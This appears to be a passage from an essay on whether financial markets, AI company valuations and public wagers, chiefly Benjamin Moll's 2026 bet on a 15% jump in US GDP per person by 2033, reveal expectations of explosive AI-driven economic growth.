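Historical evidence offers some support for the link, but it is limited. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher long-term real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth. But the American data begin only in 1999 and include no growth close to 10%. If investors are no better informed about AI than the superforecasters were in 2022, we can learn little from bond prices beyond what investors believe.

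### What AI company valuations imply

However, if investors will pay a trillion dollars for a company that makes language models, they seem to expect AI to transform the economy.

An economy growing at 2% a year could support several AI companies worth $1 trillion each. If such a company pays its shareholders nothing for ten years, it must be worth about $2.6 trillion at the end to give them a return of 10% a year. If mature companies then sell for 25 times their annual profit, it needs an annual profit of about $104 billion, which is only about 0.3% of today's American GDP. Some of that profit may also come out of other companies' profits, as when a firm cancels an old software subscription and pays for an AI model instead.

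The same price could reflect a very different belief. A 5% chance that the company will be worth $50 trillion in ten years is worth almost $1 trillion today at the same rate of return, even if the company is otherwise worthless. We therefore can't tell from the share price alone whether buyers expect a large, ordinary software business or are betting on a small chance of AGI.

Explosive growth would not necessarily make AI companies valuable either. If several of them sell equally good models, competition would pass most of the gain on to customers, and governments might tax or take over the rest. Higher interest rates would also reduce what future profits are worth today. A dollar of profit twenty years from now is worth about 55 cents today at a real interest rate of 3%, but only 12 cents at 11%. A boom that raised rates that far would have to raise future profits more than fourfold to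 keep share prices where they were.

Forecasts of physical investment have a similar limit, because people who differ widely about what AI will do to GDP appear to agree about how much data centre capacity companies will build. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, or growth of about 17% a year. Superforecasters expect 86 gigawatts and the public 83.

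### Moll's bet on explosive growth

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll offered on X to bet against an AI-driven growth explosion, and within two days he had opponents and an ally. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore doesn't count. Only human beings count as persons.

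| Fast-growth side | Stake | No-fast-growth side | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, a philosopher | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The amounts rise with inflation. The bet ends as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter, or in early 2034 if they never do. If a result falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, both sides will wait for the Bureau of Economic Analysis' third estimate. Neither has put money in escrow, so each is relying on the other's reputation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

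The bet may have grown by November. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which summarises a post by the economist Arnold Kling, says Moll is risking $80,000 to win $20,000. It also lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and the economist Robin Hanson on the other, though neither man appears in the August terms.

Odds of 4 to 1 imply a 20% chance, but neither side has to believe that figure. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% would gladly bet on fast growth, and someone who thinks it is 3% would gladly bet against it. The fast-growth side needs a chance above 20% to break even, because money is worth less to people who have become richer, which is also why expected growth raises interest rates. If incomes were one and a half times as high when the bet was won, and γ were 1, a $100,000 prize would feel like $67,000,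 and Albanie would need at least a 27% chance for the bet to be worth taking on purely selfish grounds. An economist writing in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) thinks neither side is bluffing and would side with Moll.

The bet is a good test of explosive growth by 2033 but a very poor test of anything milder. If income per person grew by 10% every year from 2027 to 2033, it would nearly double and almost every economist would have been badly wrong, but Moll would still collect his $10,000. Six years of 3% growth followed by one year of 15% would cost him $40,000, even though growth would have averaged only 4.6%. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario barely qualifies. Total GDP in that scenario grows by 15.4% in the year to the start of 2030, or about 15.1% per person with population growth of 0.3% a year. That is within the range where the bet can't be settled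 until the third estimate.

A win for Moll would also be weak evidence, while a loss would be much stronger evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives the 15% year a 25% chance and another gives it 5%. An observer who was undecided between them should favour the second by 56 to 44 if it doesn't happen, and the first by 83 to 17 if it does.

Older bets have the same gap in the middle. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett wins a bet against Ted Sanders if world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043, according to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. Bryan Caplan, the economist who writes the Bet On It blog, was also ready to bet against Barnett on growth, though he expected to lose an earlier bet with him about AI. Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, described in Bet On It's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, covers both extremes,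 a catastrophe that halves world output and a productivity explosion. Caplan has promised to try to count production that official statistics miss, such as things AI systems build in space.

Yet much of the disagreement is about growth rates too low to affect the outcome of any of these bets. The economist Gad Levanon, whom EconoTimes also quotes, expects American growth of 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, well above the official baseline and far below 15%. A bet on income per person at the end of 2033, with a payout that rose with the final figure, would be more useful because it would distinguish between forecasts that lead to the same result in Moll's bet. Seven years of growth would raise income per person by 15% at 2% a year, 32% at 4%, 61% at 7% and 95% at 10%.
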